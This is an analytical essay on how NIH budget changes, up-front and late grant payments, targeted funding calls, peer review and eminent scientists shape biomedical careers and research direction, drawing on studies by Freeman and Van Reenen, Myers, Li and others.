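The effect on applicants is clearest in the R01, NIH's standard investigator-initiated grant, which a biomedical scientist usually needs to run an independent laboratory. The figures below come from Freeman and Van Reenen and include a few equivalent grants.

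| Year | Applications from researchers new to NIH funding | Awards | Success rate | Applications from previously funded researchers | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8,515 | 1,903 | 22.3% | 7,404 | 3,240 | 43.8% |
| 1998 | 6,817 | 1,545 | 22.7% | 13,666 | 4,782 | 35.0% |
| 2003 | 8,377 | 1,720 | 20.5% | 16,325 | 5,730 | 35.1% |
| 2006 | 9,399 | 1,384 | 14.7% | 19,822 | 4,677 | 23.6% |

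NIH made 6,061 of these awards in 2006, fewer than the 6,327 it made in 1998, although its budget had roughly doubled in between. One reason is that the average new R01 grew from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006. The number of awards fell more gradually than in the worked example, by 6% in the first year after the surge and 19% after three years, perhaps partly because the budget still grew a little in 2004 and 2005.

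Applications kept rising as awards fell. They increased by 18% between 2003 and 2006, and the overall success rate dropped from 30% to 21%. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the rate would have been about 25%, so the extra applications account for roughly two-fifths of the decline.

Applications rose as the chances of success fell. Freeman and Van Reenen explain that researchers can submit more than one proposal, and those who risk losing their laboratory will keep trying. By 2007, the average new award took 2.1 submissions, up from 1.7 in 2003, and only about 8% of first submissions succeeded. One infectious-disease researcher told a Senate panel that he now spent about 60% of his time on applications, up from 30%. Low success rates may also make researchers more cautious about what they propose. The number of people who applied in a given year also rose, by 15% between 2003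 and 2006. Some were newcomers who had trained or found posts during the surge, and others were researchers whom NIH had turned down the year before.

The success rate for NIH's research project grants, a wider group that includes R01s, fell from above 30% to 20% or less within about two years of the doubling's end and stayed close to that level until 2024, according to *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (2026) by Jeremy Berg, who ran one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011. Applications grew fastest just after the surge. Berg's statistical model therefore uses the budgets of the two preceding years to predict the number of applications, and it predicts larger increases after budget growth slows.

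*Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020* reports that NIH's budget in 2013 was 21.7% below its 2003 level in real terms and that it rose by 37.4%, before inflation, between 2015 and 2020. By Berg's figures, these increases only brought the budget back to nearly its 2003 purchasing power, and by then many more applications were competing for it.

### Who bore the cost

Doctoral programs could not train scientists fast enough to meet the demand created by NIH's extra funding, so laboratories hired postdoctoral researchers, many of them from abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of postdocs rose quickly during the doubling of NIH's budget, while the number of principal investigators barely changed. About half of the foreign-born postdocs had also trained abroad. Because laboratories could recruit from other countries, falling pay or poor prospects in the United States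 did not have to reduce the number of applicants, which weakened a normal check on growth.

*Survey of checkpoints along the pathway to diverse biomedical research faculty* finds that American universities awarded 64% more doctorates in the biological sciences in 2008 than in 2002, partly because NIH's budget had doubled and partly because programmes admitted more international students. Most of that increase came after the budget had stopped growing in real terms.

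Their chances of a university career were already declining. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of those in the 2000s to find positions in academic research. *Shaping the Future of Research*, a paper by junior scientists, reports that 17.3% of people with life-science doctorates held a tenure-track post five years after graduating in 1993, compared with 10.6% in 2010. The 2010 figure is below the 16% that R0 implies, though some people get such a post later.

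Scientists also waited longer for independence. The average age at which a researcher won a first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Researchers aged 35 or younger received 22% of the grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. Most of this trend predates the doubling, and Freeman and Van Reenen attribute it mainly to a system in which senior scientists hold the grants and younger ones work in their laboratories, rather than to the surge. They criticize NIH for not using the doubling's extra $13 billion a year to change this.

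It is hard to tell how much more science the doubling of NIH's budget produced. American biomedical publications rose at a steady rate after 1999, with no obvious acceleration, but nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and a count of papers does not measure their quality. The evidence on careers is better. The surge drew in many more people than NIH could later fund, and it did little to increase the number who could choose their own research questions.

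### Up-front payment in 2025 and 2026

Changing when grants are paid can have the same effect as a stalled budget. NIH's success rate fell sharply in 2025, when the agency began paying for more projects up front. But up-front payment also frees future budgets from old commitments and lets a project continue through a government shutdown, as R&D World's *What the NIH's new funding model means for your lab* explains.

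Switching to up-front payment temporarily reduces the number of new grants. If the agency in the worked example paid for all new grants up front, it would still owe 75 of its 100 units to older grants. The remaining 25 would buy only about six four-year grants in the first year, instead of 25. It could start 12 or 13 in the second year, 19 in the third and 25 again in the fourth. If it used up-front payment for only half of its uncommitted money, it could start about 16 grants in the first year, a fall of 37.5%. R&D World reports a similar projection by Berg, in which doing this cuts the number of grants from about 10,000 to 6,200.

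The actual fall was smaller and, for new awards, brief. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), whose members include the medical schools that receive much of NIH's money, counted the grants awarded in each fiscal year. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) gives these figures:

| Fiscal year | All outside grants | Change in new and competitively renewed grants since 2024 | Share of competitive research project grants paid up front |
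|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 64,000 | – | 10% |
| 2025 | just under 58,500 | −19% | 25% |
| 2026 | about 56,600 | −2% | 22% |

Congress helped limit the damage by rejecting the White House's proposed cut for 2026, keeping the appropriation close to its earlier level, and barring NIH from spending more on up-front payment than it had in 2025. Also, about half of the research project grants that NIH paid up front were small two-year awards, which use much less money than a full R01. Projects that had received all their money in 2025 needed none in 2026, which probably left more for new awards. The continuing fall in the total number of grants exaggerates the loss of research, because a prepaid project no longer appears in the count each year.

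National totals can also hide a much worse year in a single field. Members of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine received about as much NIH money in 2025 as in 2024, according to *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research*, but their new and competitively renewed awards fell by 51%. Their competitive R01s at the National Cancer Institute fell by 80%. NIH maintained its spending on the field largely by extending existing projects late in the year. Established groups kept their money, but medical physicists seeking a first grant were much less likely to get one.

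### When the money arrives late

NIH spent its full budget for outside research in both years, but paid much of it out late. By the end of March 2026 it had made 54% fewer competitive awards than in the same period of 2024, although it caught up by September. Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants* (2026) reports that Berg blamed the delays on political screening of proposals, the White House budget office's limits on access to funds, and vacancies among NIH's leaders. The health department instead blamed the government shutdown of October and November 2025.

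Late payments also disrupted existing projects. Before 2025, the annual instalments of a multi-year grant tended to arrive a few days early. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) found that 3.9% of instalments came at least 90 days late in 2025 and 2.7% in 2026, compared with 0.7% in 2021–2024. When his own payment failed to arrive, Ryan Gutenkunst, who heads a biology department at the University of Arizona, began planning whom to lay off. His university lent him the money until the payment came two and a half months later. He said such bridge funding can cover only 90 days.

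An earlier study suggests that laboratories cut spending when a grant lapses, even if it is later renewed. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) used payment records from 31 universities to follow R01 projects that reached the end of their four or five years and were eventually renewed by NIH. It compared laboratories whose new money came more than 30 days late with those that had no such gap. Among laboratories with only one R01, the interrupted group spent 26% less in an average month over the two years around the renewal date, and 94% less at the lowest point. Spending began to fall before the old grant expired, as scientists prepared for a gap, and took about nine months after expiry to catch up. Most of the reduction was in payments to employees.

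Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending steady, although they too paid somewhat fewer people. Late payment therefore harms those with a single grant most, including many early-career scientists.

The 94% figure probably overstates how much research was lost, because Tham could see only spending from NIH grants, not bridge money from the university. Interruptions were also not random, and NIH may have first renewed the projects it thought best, although this seems more likely to explain a difference in results than a sudden drop in spending. His estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether the gaps reduced output. The late instalments of 2025 and 2026 also differ from the gaps he studied, since they affected projects that NIH had already approved for several years. Scientists on those projects have more reason to expect the money, but they still cannot pay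 staff with it until it arrives.

To remedy such gaps, Freeman and Van Reenen had proposed adding to each grant a small payment that the university would have to save and use to support researchers when budgets level off. They admitted it was hard to predict how well this would work.

AAMC reports that NIH made fewer training and career-development awards in 2025 than in 2024, and fewer again in 2026, and that some institutions have reduced graduate enrolment. If a doctorate takes six years, a smaller intake in 2026 will not reduce the number of graduates until about 2032, when it might ease competition for posts. But universities are cutting enrolment because they can't predict next year's funding, and the size of the cuts has little to do with how many researchers the field will need in the 2030s.

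The next budget is uncertain as well. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Congress may again decide otherwise.

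## How far targeted grants move researchers to new topics

A larger research budget can bring more people into a field without changing what they study. An agency that wants particular questions answered can issue a targeted call. The call changes the field's direction only if it attracts researchers who would otherwise have studied something else and they then do the new work. Studies of American and British grants suggest that few researchers change topics substantially for the money, and that those who do tend to return gradually to their earlier topics when it runs out.

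### The price of changing topic

A researcher deciding whether to answer a call for proposals has to weigh the size of the award, her chance of winning it and the distance between its topic and her present work. Suppose she has a 20% chance of winning $2 million for a project on her usual topic, so that applying is worth $400,000 on average. A call offers the same sum for a neighbouring topic, where less competition raises her chance to 30% and the average value to $600,000. If the two applications take equal effort, she should answer the call only if she would lose less than $200,000 by changing topic.

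The elasticity of direction is how far researchers will move from their present work for a given increase in expected funding. If it is low, an agency must pay a lot for a small change. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated it from NIH records and concluded that the costs of switching are large.

Changing topics can require new equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Researchers who move also lose the use of specialised knowledge, and many prefer the work they already do. Moving may also hurt their reputation. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) examined nearly a million biomedical publications and found that teams with more experience in a paper's topic were more likely to produce one of the most cited 5%. This is only a correlation, but a researcher who expects it to hold has a reason not to change topics.

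### Myers's study of NIH calls

Myers paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the NIH calls they could have entered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in only about one of every 1,800 pairs.

To measure distance, he used the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. It scores two documents by the topics they share:

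similarity of *a* and *b* = Σⱼ λⱼ(*a*) × λⱼ(*b*) ÷ *f*ⱼ

Here λⱼ(*a*) rises with the number of times topic *j* appears in document *a*, and *f*ⱼ is how common the topic is across all documents. Rare topics count for more, so a shared topic found in one paper in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as an equally prominent one found in one paper in 100. Myers compared each call with each scientist's earlier publications. For applicants, he also compared the proposal with their earlier work, and he used this to estimate how far the other scientists would have had to move.

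His entry model then relates the decision to apply to similarity and money:

chance that scientist *i* enters call *j* = *F*(*s*ᵢⱼ) + *G*(*p*ⱼ) + δ*n*ᵢⱼ + γ*X*ⱼ + error

Here *s* is the similarity between the scientist's work and the call, *p* is the money set aside, *n* is the number of rivals the scientist expects, and *X* stands for other features of the call, such as its year and institute. The elasticity is the effect of money on entry divided by the effect of similarity. The estimate combines the difficulty of changing topic with the lower chance of winning without a record in the new one.

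The effect of money is harder to estimate because nobody recorded how many competitors each scientist expected. The number who actually entered is a poor substitute, since a call may be popular for reasons that do not appear in the data. Myers instead predicted each scientist's chance of entering from the call's features and its similarity to their work, then, for each scientist, added up the predictions for all the others. Using this total raised the estimated effect of money by about 70% in one version of the model, presumably because large sums also attract more competition.

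Even so, similarity mattered much more than money. In the versions that allow for rivals, a rise of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in similarity increased entry three to six times as much as the same rise in money. Most of the response came from scientists already very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

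Myers's main estimate is that a scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. For that team, a project on a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus is one standard deviation less similar to its earlier work than a trial of a dengue vaccine, although both projects also use rhesus monkeys and most outsiders would consider them nearly the same job.

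The 2018 working paper gave the same fourfold figure and put its cost at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science*. The published abstract replaces the dollar amount with a statement that a small change requires substantial funding. In 2018 Myers judged the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research to be about equal, but by 2020 he thought the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset by the higher productivity of the scientists who pursued it.

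In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) writes that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%. That is more than NIH awards under any of its common grants, and more than the $2–3 million that a typical call reserves for all its winners combined. Yet he also notes that changes of about 30% are common. Scientists presumably make most of them for other reasons, such as a surprising result or a new technique.

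Award sizes also suggest that scientists cannot change topic freely. If they could, they would enter any unusually generous competition until it was no better than the rest. In Myers's data, targeted awards were about 8% larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year, and 12–22% larger when he compared awards to the same scientist. A premium this small would hardly make it worthwhile for anyone to move far, which fits the finding that most applicants were already close to the topic.

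The fourfold figure could still be too high or too low, because NIH does not choose its topics at random. Its staff look for neglected subjects, and Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said that calls could fund risky work that ordinary review might reject. If NIH offered the most money for the least popular topics, the model would understate how strongly money attracts researchers and overstate how hard it is for them to change topics. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patients' groups. These topics may be more attractive than average, and that could bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

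The estimate also applies to single competitions, which NIH rarely repeats. A scientist has less reason to buy equipment and learn a new subject for one award than for a programme that will last twenty years. The federal programme that built clinical psychology offered decades of training grants and a large employer after training, so we can't use Myers's figures to predict how researchers would respond to that kind of commitment.

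### Whether the change lasts

Myers compared equally good proposals that won or lost funding, including 4,949 applications to targeted calls. Applicants who won targeted grants published more than those who lost, and their papers were closer to the call's objectives. Both effects faded after four to five years, about the length of a typical NIH grant.

British scientists showed a similar pattern. Emil Madsen, of Aarhus University, and Mathias Wullum Nielsen (2024) compared the research of about 10,000 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience before, during and after their grants. Those with thematic grants, the British equivalent of targeted ones, changed their interests slightly more than comparable scientists who had proposed their own topics. When the grants expired, both groups tended to return towards their original interests.

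Rejected applicants may also move towards a call's topic, which makes the effect of the funding harder to detect. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) studied calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent funder of science, engineering and medicine. It found that funded and rejected applicants moved towards the topic of the call at a similar rate.

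The details appear in an earlier version, Mancuso and Broström (2023), *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*. The foundation received 1,234 applications to 21 calls between 2011 and 2018 and funded 152 of them. Mancuso and Broström sorted the words in paper titles and abstracts into 200 statistical topics and compared each paper with the text of the call. They then matched applicants with similar Swedish scientists who had not applied, and followed both groups from five years before the call to five years after.

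Applicants moved towards the call by 0.123 standard deviations more than the matched non-applicants, and rejected applicants alone moved by 0.116. The gap between winners and losers was −0.016, statistically indistinguishable from zero. (These units are not comparable with Myers's, because the two studies measure similarity differently.)

Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal can itself redirect research. Applicants read about the topic, develop ideas and meet collaborators, and some then find other money or pursue a cheaper version of the project. But people may apply because they already plan to move to the topic. The topics of applicants and non-applicants followed parallel trends before the calls, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, plans that had not yet led to a paper would not show up in these trends. Mancuso and Broström accept that they have not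 fully separated the effect of applying from the kind of people who apply.

The result may differ from Myers's because of how broad the calls were. One Swedish call was for "Software Intensive Systems", a subject broad enough to include many existing projects, so a winner could satisfy it without changing their research much. NIH's calls are usually much narrower. Mancuso and Broström might also have missed a small effect, because they had only 152 winning applications.

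Brady, Traag and colleagues are conducting a larger comparison, described in their 2025 conference abstract *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. It covers 100 targeted and 70 non-targeted programmes, mostly in Switzerland and Norway. They compare researchers' topics before and after each grant and use the non-targeted programmes to account for changes that would have happened anyway. Their initial results show that targeted funding aligns closely with what scientists publish, but this could be because funders choose people who already work on the topic.

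Larger grants may not move researchers to new topics, even when they come with no conditions on topic. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American professors hypothetical grants of random size and length, which they could spend on any project. Professors offered more money were more likely to say they would expand ongoing projects and less likely to choose work less related to what they were doing. But a realistic change in a grant's size or length shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters mainly because it affects who applies.

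### When projects change more than papers

An agency can change its portfolio by funding different people, without persuading any scientist to change topics. Researchers can also write proposals that sound new and then continue their existing work. A comparison of European and American health programmes is the nearest thing to large-scale evidence on whether targeted grants move researchers to new topics.

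*Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 26,510 projects funded since 2008. The European Union funds collaborative health research through strategic calls, which officials rewrite as priorities change. For comparison, the study included grants from the European Research Council, which lets scientists choose their own topics, and three types of NIH collaborative grant, which give researchers more choice of topic than the EU's calls do.

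Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues classified projects as basic biomedical research, treatment, diagnosis, risks in the population, or health management and policy. They sorted 50 projects by hand, then trained software to sort the rest. They also analysed the projects' publications.

The EU's collaborative projects shifted markedly towards diagnosis, population health and health systems. Projects funded by the European Research Council and by two of the three NIH grant types changed less and remained mostly basic research. This suggests that strategic calls can change a funder's portfolio faster than letting researchers choose the topics. But the publications from the collaborative projects changed only moderately, and basic biomedical research remained central to them.

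Relabelling could produce this gap if, for example, a basic scientist promised a diagnostic test in the project summary and then published mostly on the biology behind it. The gap also has innocent explanations. Papers appear years after a project begins, a laboratory may publish ten papers in the time a clinical trial takes to produce one, and a diagnostic test may require new basic research. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues describe the result as a partial translation of priorities into output and do not accuse anyone of disguising old work.

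Researchers have a clear motive to relabel their existing work, since they can rewrite a summary in an afternoon but would need years to rebuild a laboratory. Grove (2017), in a thesis based on interviews with British academics, describes growing pressure on them to fit their research to the priorities of funders or the government. A careful writer can fit more existing work into a broader call. Researchers can also use relabelling to avoid words that a government dislikes.

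### Switching, relabelling and newcomers

A topic can appear to grow after a call for proposals because established researchers switch to it, because they relabel what they already do, or because new researchers begin their careers on it. Project summaries look much the same in each case, so an agency that counts only the projects it has funded cannot tell which has happened.

| What to examine | If researchers switch | If they relabel | If newcomers enter |
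|---|---|---|---|
| Project summaries | Move towards the call | Move towards the call | Move towards the call |
| An established researcher's methods, data and cited literature | Change | Stay much the same | Need not change |
| People whose first papers are on the topic | Need not increase | Need not increase | Increase |

Publications are better evidence than proposals, but researchers can also write a fashionable abstract for a paper. A stronger test would compare the experiments themselves. University payment records, like those Tham used to study late grants, could show whether winners bought different equipment or hired people with different skills. Independent experts could compare the methods of papers from before and after the grant without knowing which were which. The study would also need to include rejected applicants and continue for several years after the money ended.

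Myers and the Swedish and British studies all measure change against a scientist's earlier work, so they can easily miss students choosing a first topic, who have hardly any. These students have no laboratory to rebuild and little specialised knowledge to lose. Changing direction should therefore be much easier for them than for established scientists, but none of these studies estimates how much easier.

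This matters most in a young field. Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers to 300 in ten years while 5% of the original members leave each year. Only about 60 of them will remain, so 80% of the field will have joined during the decade. In a mature field with the same departure rate and no growth, the figure would be 40%. If established scientists are as reluctant to move as Myers estimates, most recruits to the young field will have to be students and recent graduates. AI safety, for which governments issue calls for proposals, is a young field of this kind.

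Researchers may also stay longer with their first topic than with one they take up in mid-career because of a grant. Alnor cites a study which found that sociologists who kept publishing on topics close to their dissertations were more likely to become supervisors themselves. If that holds in other fields, new researchers will often be trained by people who stayed with the subject they were first taught.

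But newcomers need someone to train them, and a young field may have few people who can. The first established researchers to switch are therefore unusually valuable. American professors in engineering and biomedicine train between six and eight doctoral graduates in a career, so a grant that looks extravagant for moving one professor may be reasonable if it founds a research group. But if the professor has only relabelled a project, training students makes the funder's problem worse, because they will learn the old subject under a new name.

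In 2019, Myers knew of no grant meant solely to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. A more recent NIH call for basic research involving human participants comes closer. It requires applicants to describe their change in research direction and forbids preliminary data, which removes one advantage of proposing work already begun.

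## How grant review and established leaders narrow a field's questions

Most NIH applicants need preliminary data, so they must do part of the research before anyone pays for it. Li (2013) observes in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* that the standard for large grants is so high that scientists often apply with nearly finished work, and commonly publish it even if NIH turns them down. This favours questions that a laboratory can already afford to study. Critics of grant review add that reviewers narrow the choice further by marking down ideas that are new or unlike their own. Experiments and funding data partly support this complaint, but they also suggest that the reviewers with the strongest preferences often know the most about the proposal.

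### How a panel reaches its score

In the years Li studied, an NIH study section had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. They were working scientists, usually with grants of their own. Up to three members gave each application an initial score, and the section used these scores to reject between a third and a half of the applications without discussion. All the members then discussed the rest and scored each one from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst).

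Scientists often complain that a single sceptic can sink a proposal. A sceptic has much more influence as one of the three initial reviewers than in the final vote. If two initial reviewers give a proposal 1.5, a 5.0 from the third worsens the average from 1.5 to 2.67, which might be bad enough to prevent any discussion. In the final vote, if 24 members give it 1.5 and one gives it 5.0, the average worsens only to 1.64, which matters only if the proposal is close to the funding line.

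A sceptical reviewer can also persuade others to lower their scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports field experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, saw other people's scores and could then change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators worked on similar subjects made no measurable difference.

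An application's percentile depends only on how it compares with others that the same section reviewed that year. The best application in a section on a fading subject therefore gets as good a percentile as the best one in a section on a thriving subject. Institutes that fund by percentile thus protect an established subject for as long as scientists keep applying. Li notes that most applications fit only one or two of the roughly 180 standing sections. A proposal that fits none of them well must go to reviewers who specialise in something else.

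Applicants usually know who the permanent members are and can write with them in mind. A researcher who expects NIH to be biased against her field may also put less effort into the research and the application, Li told Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*. Proposals from that field would then be weaker, and reviewers could reject them for good reasons.

Scientists once had less need to please a review panel. In the 1950s NIH funded about 60% of applications, which were four pages long, and grantees could in practice spend the money as they saw fit. Mike Lauer told Statecraft that this changed after 1962, when Representative Lawrence Fountain held hearings on NIH's loose oversight and Congress began to insist that scientists carry out the projects they had proposed. Lauer considers incremental research a symptom of too many scientists competing for too little money. Job security also seems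 to affect risk-taking. In the survey by Myers and Tham, longer hypothetical grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure, and even then only slightly.

### An experiment with real proposals

Reviewers are hard to test because nobody knows a proposal's true quality. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues got around this by having many people score the same proposals. They worked with an American medical school to redesign a grant competition on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. In the first stage, applicants submitted only research ideas, in about six pages. This stage drew 150 proposals, and the best 12 won $2,500 each and helped define a second stage worth $1 million.

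The school recruited 142 of its researchers as evaluators, only some of whom had published on these diseases. Each scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

Boudreau and colleagues used the National Library of Medicine's subject keywords to compare each proposal with each evaluator's publications. They also used the keywords to rank the proposals by novelty, which they measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had not appeared in any of the 21 million articles in PubMed. A proposal with 12 keywords, for example, has 66 pairs.

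Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. The most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones, after adjusting for the proposal's quality and each evaluator's generosity. That is about half the standard deviation of the scores after the same adjustments. Because evaluators were assigned at random, it's reasonable to conclude that closeness caused the lower scores.

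Specialists may be harder on proposals close to their own work because they notice more flaws, or because they want to protect their theories or hold back rivals. Boudreau and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely. If the second were true, specialists should have been especially hard on those proposals that were also highly novel. They found no sign of this, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

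Novel proposals also scored lower. The most novel scored an estimated 2.7 points below the least novel, after adjusting for the topic, the author's record and the proposal's format. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, slightly more novelty raised the score.

This result is much less secure than the one about closeness, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues had the author information they needed for only 689 of the scores, or roughly 49 proposals at 14 evaluators each. Without controls, the penalty was 0.25 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that other differences between proposals had hidden the penalty, and that the controls reveal it. But the estimate grew tenfold when they added the controls, so it depends heavily on whether they chose the right ones.

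Boudreau and colleagues accept that the most novel proposals may also have been worse on average. A new approach is often more likely to fail, but a funder might still want it for its small chance of a large success. Evaluators' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others, although one would expect them to disagree about such gambles. They may have been unable to tell which of the unusual ideas had great potential.

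The experiment ended with the scores, so it can't show how much these preferences change a field. But rejection does seem to have lasting effects on some projects. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the lines of research that funders reject, though some of those lines were presumably not worth pursuing.

### Bias and knowledge in the same reviewer

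Danielle Li, an economist, studied the trade-off between reviewers' knowledge and their preferences at NIH itself. In her model, a reviewer gets some personal benefit from seeing work in his own area funded. If *Q* is a proposal's quality, *U* the value of the next best use of the money and *B* the reviewer's personal benefit, then he recommends funding when

expected *Q* > *U* for a proposal outside his area

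expected *Q* > *U* − *B* for a proposal in his area

Suppose a reviewer recommends only proposals that he values at 60 or more, and he adds 5 to the value of any proposal in his own area. He will reject an outside proposal that he expects to be worth 57 but recommend an equally good one in his own area. He can also judge quality more accurately in his own area, which helps strong applicants there and hurts weak ones. If his bias is too large, the committee has no reason to trust anything he says about his own subject.

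Li tested this on almost 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence over the committee. To measure the quality of rejected applications, she matched their titles to papers the applicants soon published anyway.

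Each additional permanent member of a review committee who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, for example from 20% to 20.6%. Improving an application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation had about the same effect. Close reviewers were also better at identifying high-quality work. Li estimated that if committees treated close applicants like everyone else, the quality of NIH-funded research would fall by 2–3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

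NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together, which may explain why this result differs from the medical school experiment, where evaluators gave lower scores to work near their own. Specialists may judge an anonymous proposal's methods harshly but still favour colleagues whose work they know and cite. If so, newcomers are at a disadvantage even when they study the same topic as established scientists. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also worried that students from minority groups or rural colleges may avoid a field that looks "clubby" from outside.

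She measured quality by publications and citations, and citations come largely from the reviewers' own field. If the entire field shared a mistaken assumption, panels would fund work that accepted it, colleagues would cite that work, and the reviewers would look well informed even though they had only predicted what their colleagues would like.

In March 2025 NIH's leaders announced that they would move all peer review into one office, the Center for Scientific Review, which may alter the balance between expertise and bias. Staff at the separate institutes had previously recruited specialists and trained reviewers for particular funding calls, according to *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a page on 27 UNIHTED, an advocacy site critical of the change. Li's estimates suggest that if the central office recruits fewer specialists, panels will show a little less favouritism but make slightly worse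 choices.

### What review does well

Even critics of peer review need some way to reject proposals that cannot work. A study by the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and colleagues suggests that NIH panels can do this. Lab Manager's *Researchers Peer Review System for Awarding NIH Grants Is Flawed* reports that the scores separated the top 20% of projects from those below the 50th percentile. Within the top 20%, the scores were poor predictors of which projects would later be cited most.

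This makes review less useful as success rates fall. An agency that funds 30% of applications mostly has to separate good proposals from mediocre ones. At 13%, it must choose among proposals that are nearly all good, where scores are least informative and small preferences can decide the outcome. Some reformers would therefore use panels only to remove weak applications, then choose among the rest by lottery. The medical school experiment gives some support to relying on the closest specialists instead, since they seemed best at telling the strongest proposals apart.

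Reviewers can predict which projects will be highly cited without understanding the science. Researchers at famous universities tend to receive more citations, so a panel could produce a strong correlation between its scores and later citations by favouring those universities, without reading any proposals. Studies have to control for applicants' past success to show that reviewers have any insight into their ideas.

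Public funders have also supported plenty of research with no obvious use. Lauer gives the example of research on glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. NIH and the Veterans Administration funded this work in the 1970s and 1980s, and it eventually contributed to the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. We can't infer from one success how many similar ideas the panels rejected, but it counts against the claim that reviewers fund only research with a predictable result.

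In *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) estimated how recently the ideas behind published biomedical papers had first appeared, then checked whether the NIH had supported each paper. The NIH funded papers based on fairly new ideas more often than papers based on old ones. But it funded papers based on the newest ideas less often than papers whose ideas had had at least seven years to mature, and its support for the newest ideas declined over time.

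These findings are consistent with reviewers being cautious, but published papers do not show which proposals reviewers rejected. Scientists may have proposed fewer projects based on new ideas, or first tested those ideas with other funding. Jay Bhattacharya became NIH's director in 2025, before the agency moved away from paylines, the score cutoffs used to decide which grants to fund.

### When a leading scientist dies

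Established scientists can influence a field even when they are not reviewing grants. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin measured this influence in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They identified the small subfields in which each scientist had worked using PubMed's related-article algorithm, which Myers also used to measure distance between topics. They compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had not died.

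After a leading scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published fewer papers in the subfield, while other researchers published about 8% more. Many of these other researchers came from outside the subfield and were not the scientist's established competitors. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders with useful ideas had apparently stayed away while the leader was alive.

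Direct control of grants or journals explains little of this, because few of the scientists sat on an NIH review panel or edited a leading journal when they died. Outsiders may have assumed that they could not compete with a famous scientist, or that the subfield would not welcome them. Surviving collaborators could also keep them out. Outsiders were less likely to enter subfields where the dead scientist's collaborators controlled funding or journals, or where the remaining researchers formed a close group.

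Changing who sits on review panels might therefore not be enough to open a subfield, because outsiders also have to believe that it is worth applying. But the deaths do not show that prominent scientists are bad for research as a whole. Many of the scientists who died had helped create the subfields that others later entered, and the study measured what happened after their deaths, when their discoveries were already available to everyone.

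### Consensus and orthodoxy

Reviewers who reject an unconventional proposal may be right. If twenty good experiments have failed to find an effect, a panel should want a strong reason to fund a twenty-first. A consensus is justified when researchers agree because of the evidence and would change their minds if the evidence changed. Even a justified consensus can become an orthodoxy, if researchers are penalised for doubting it however good their reasons.

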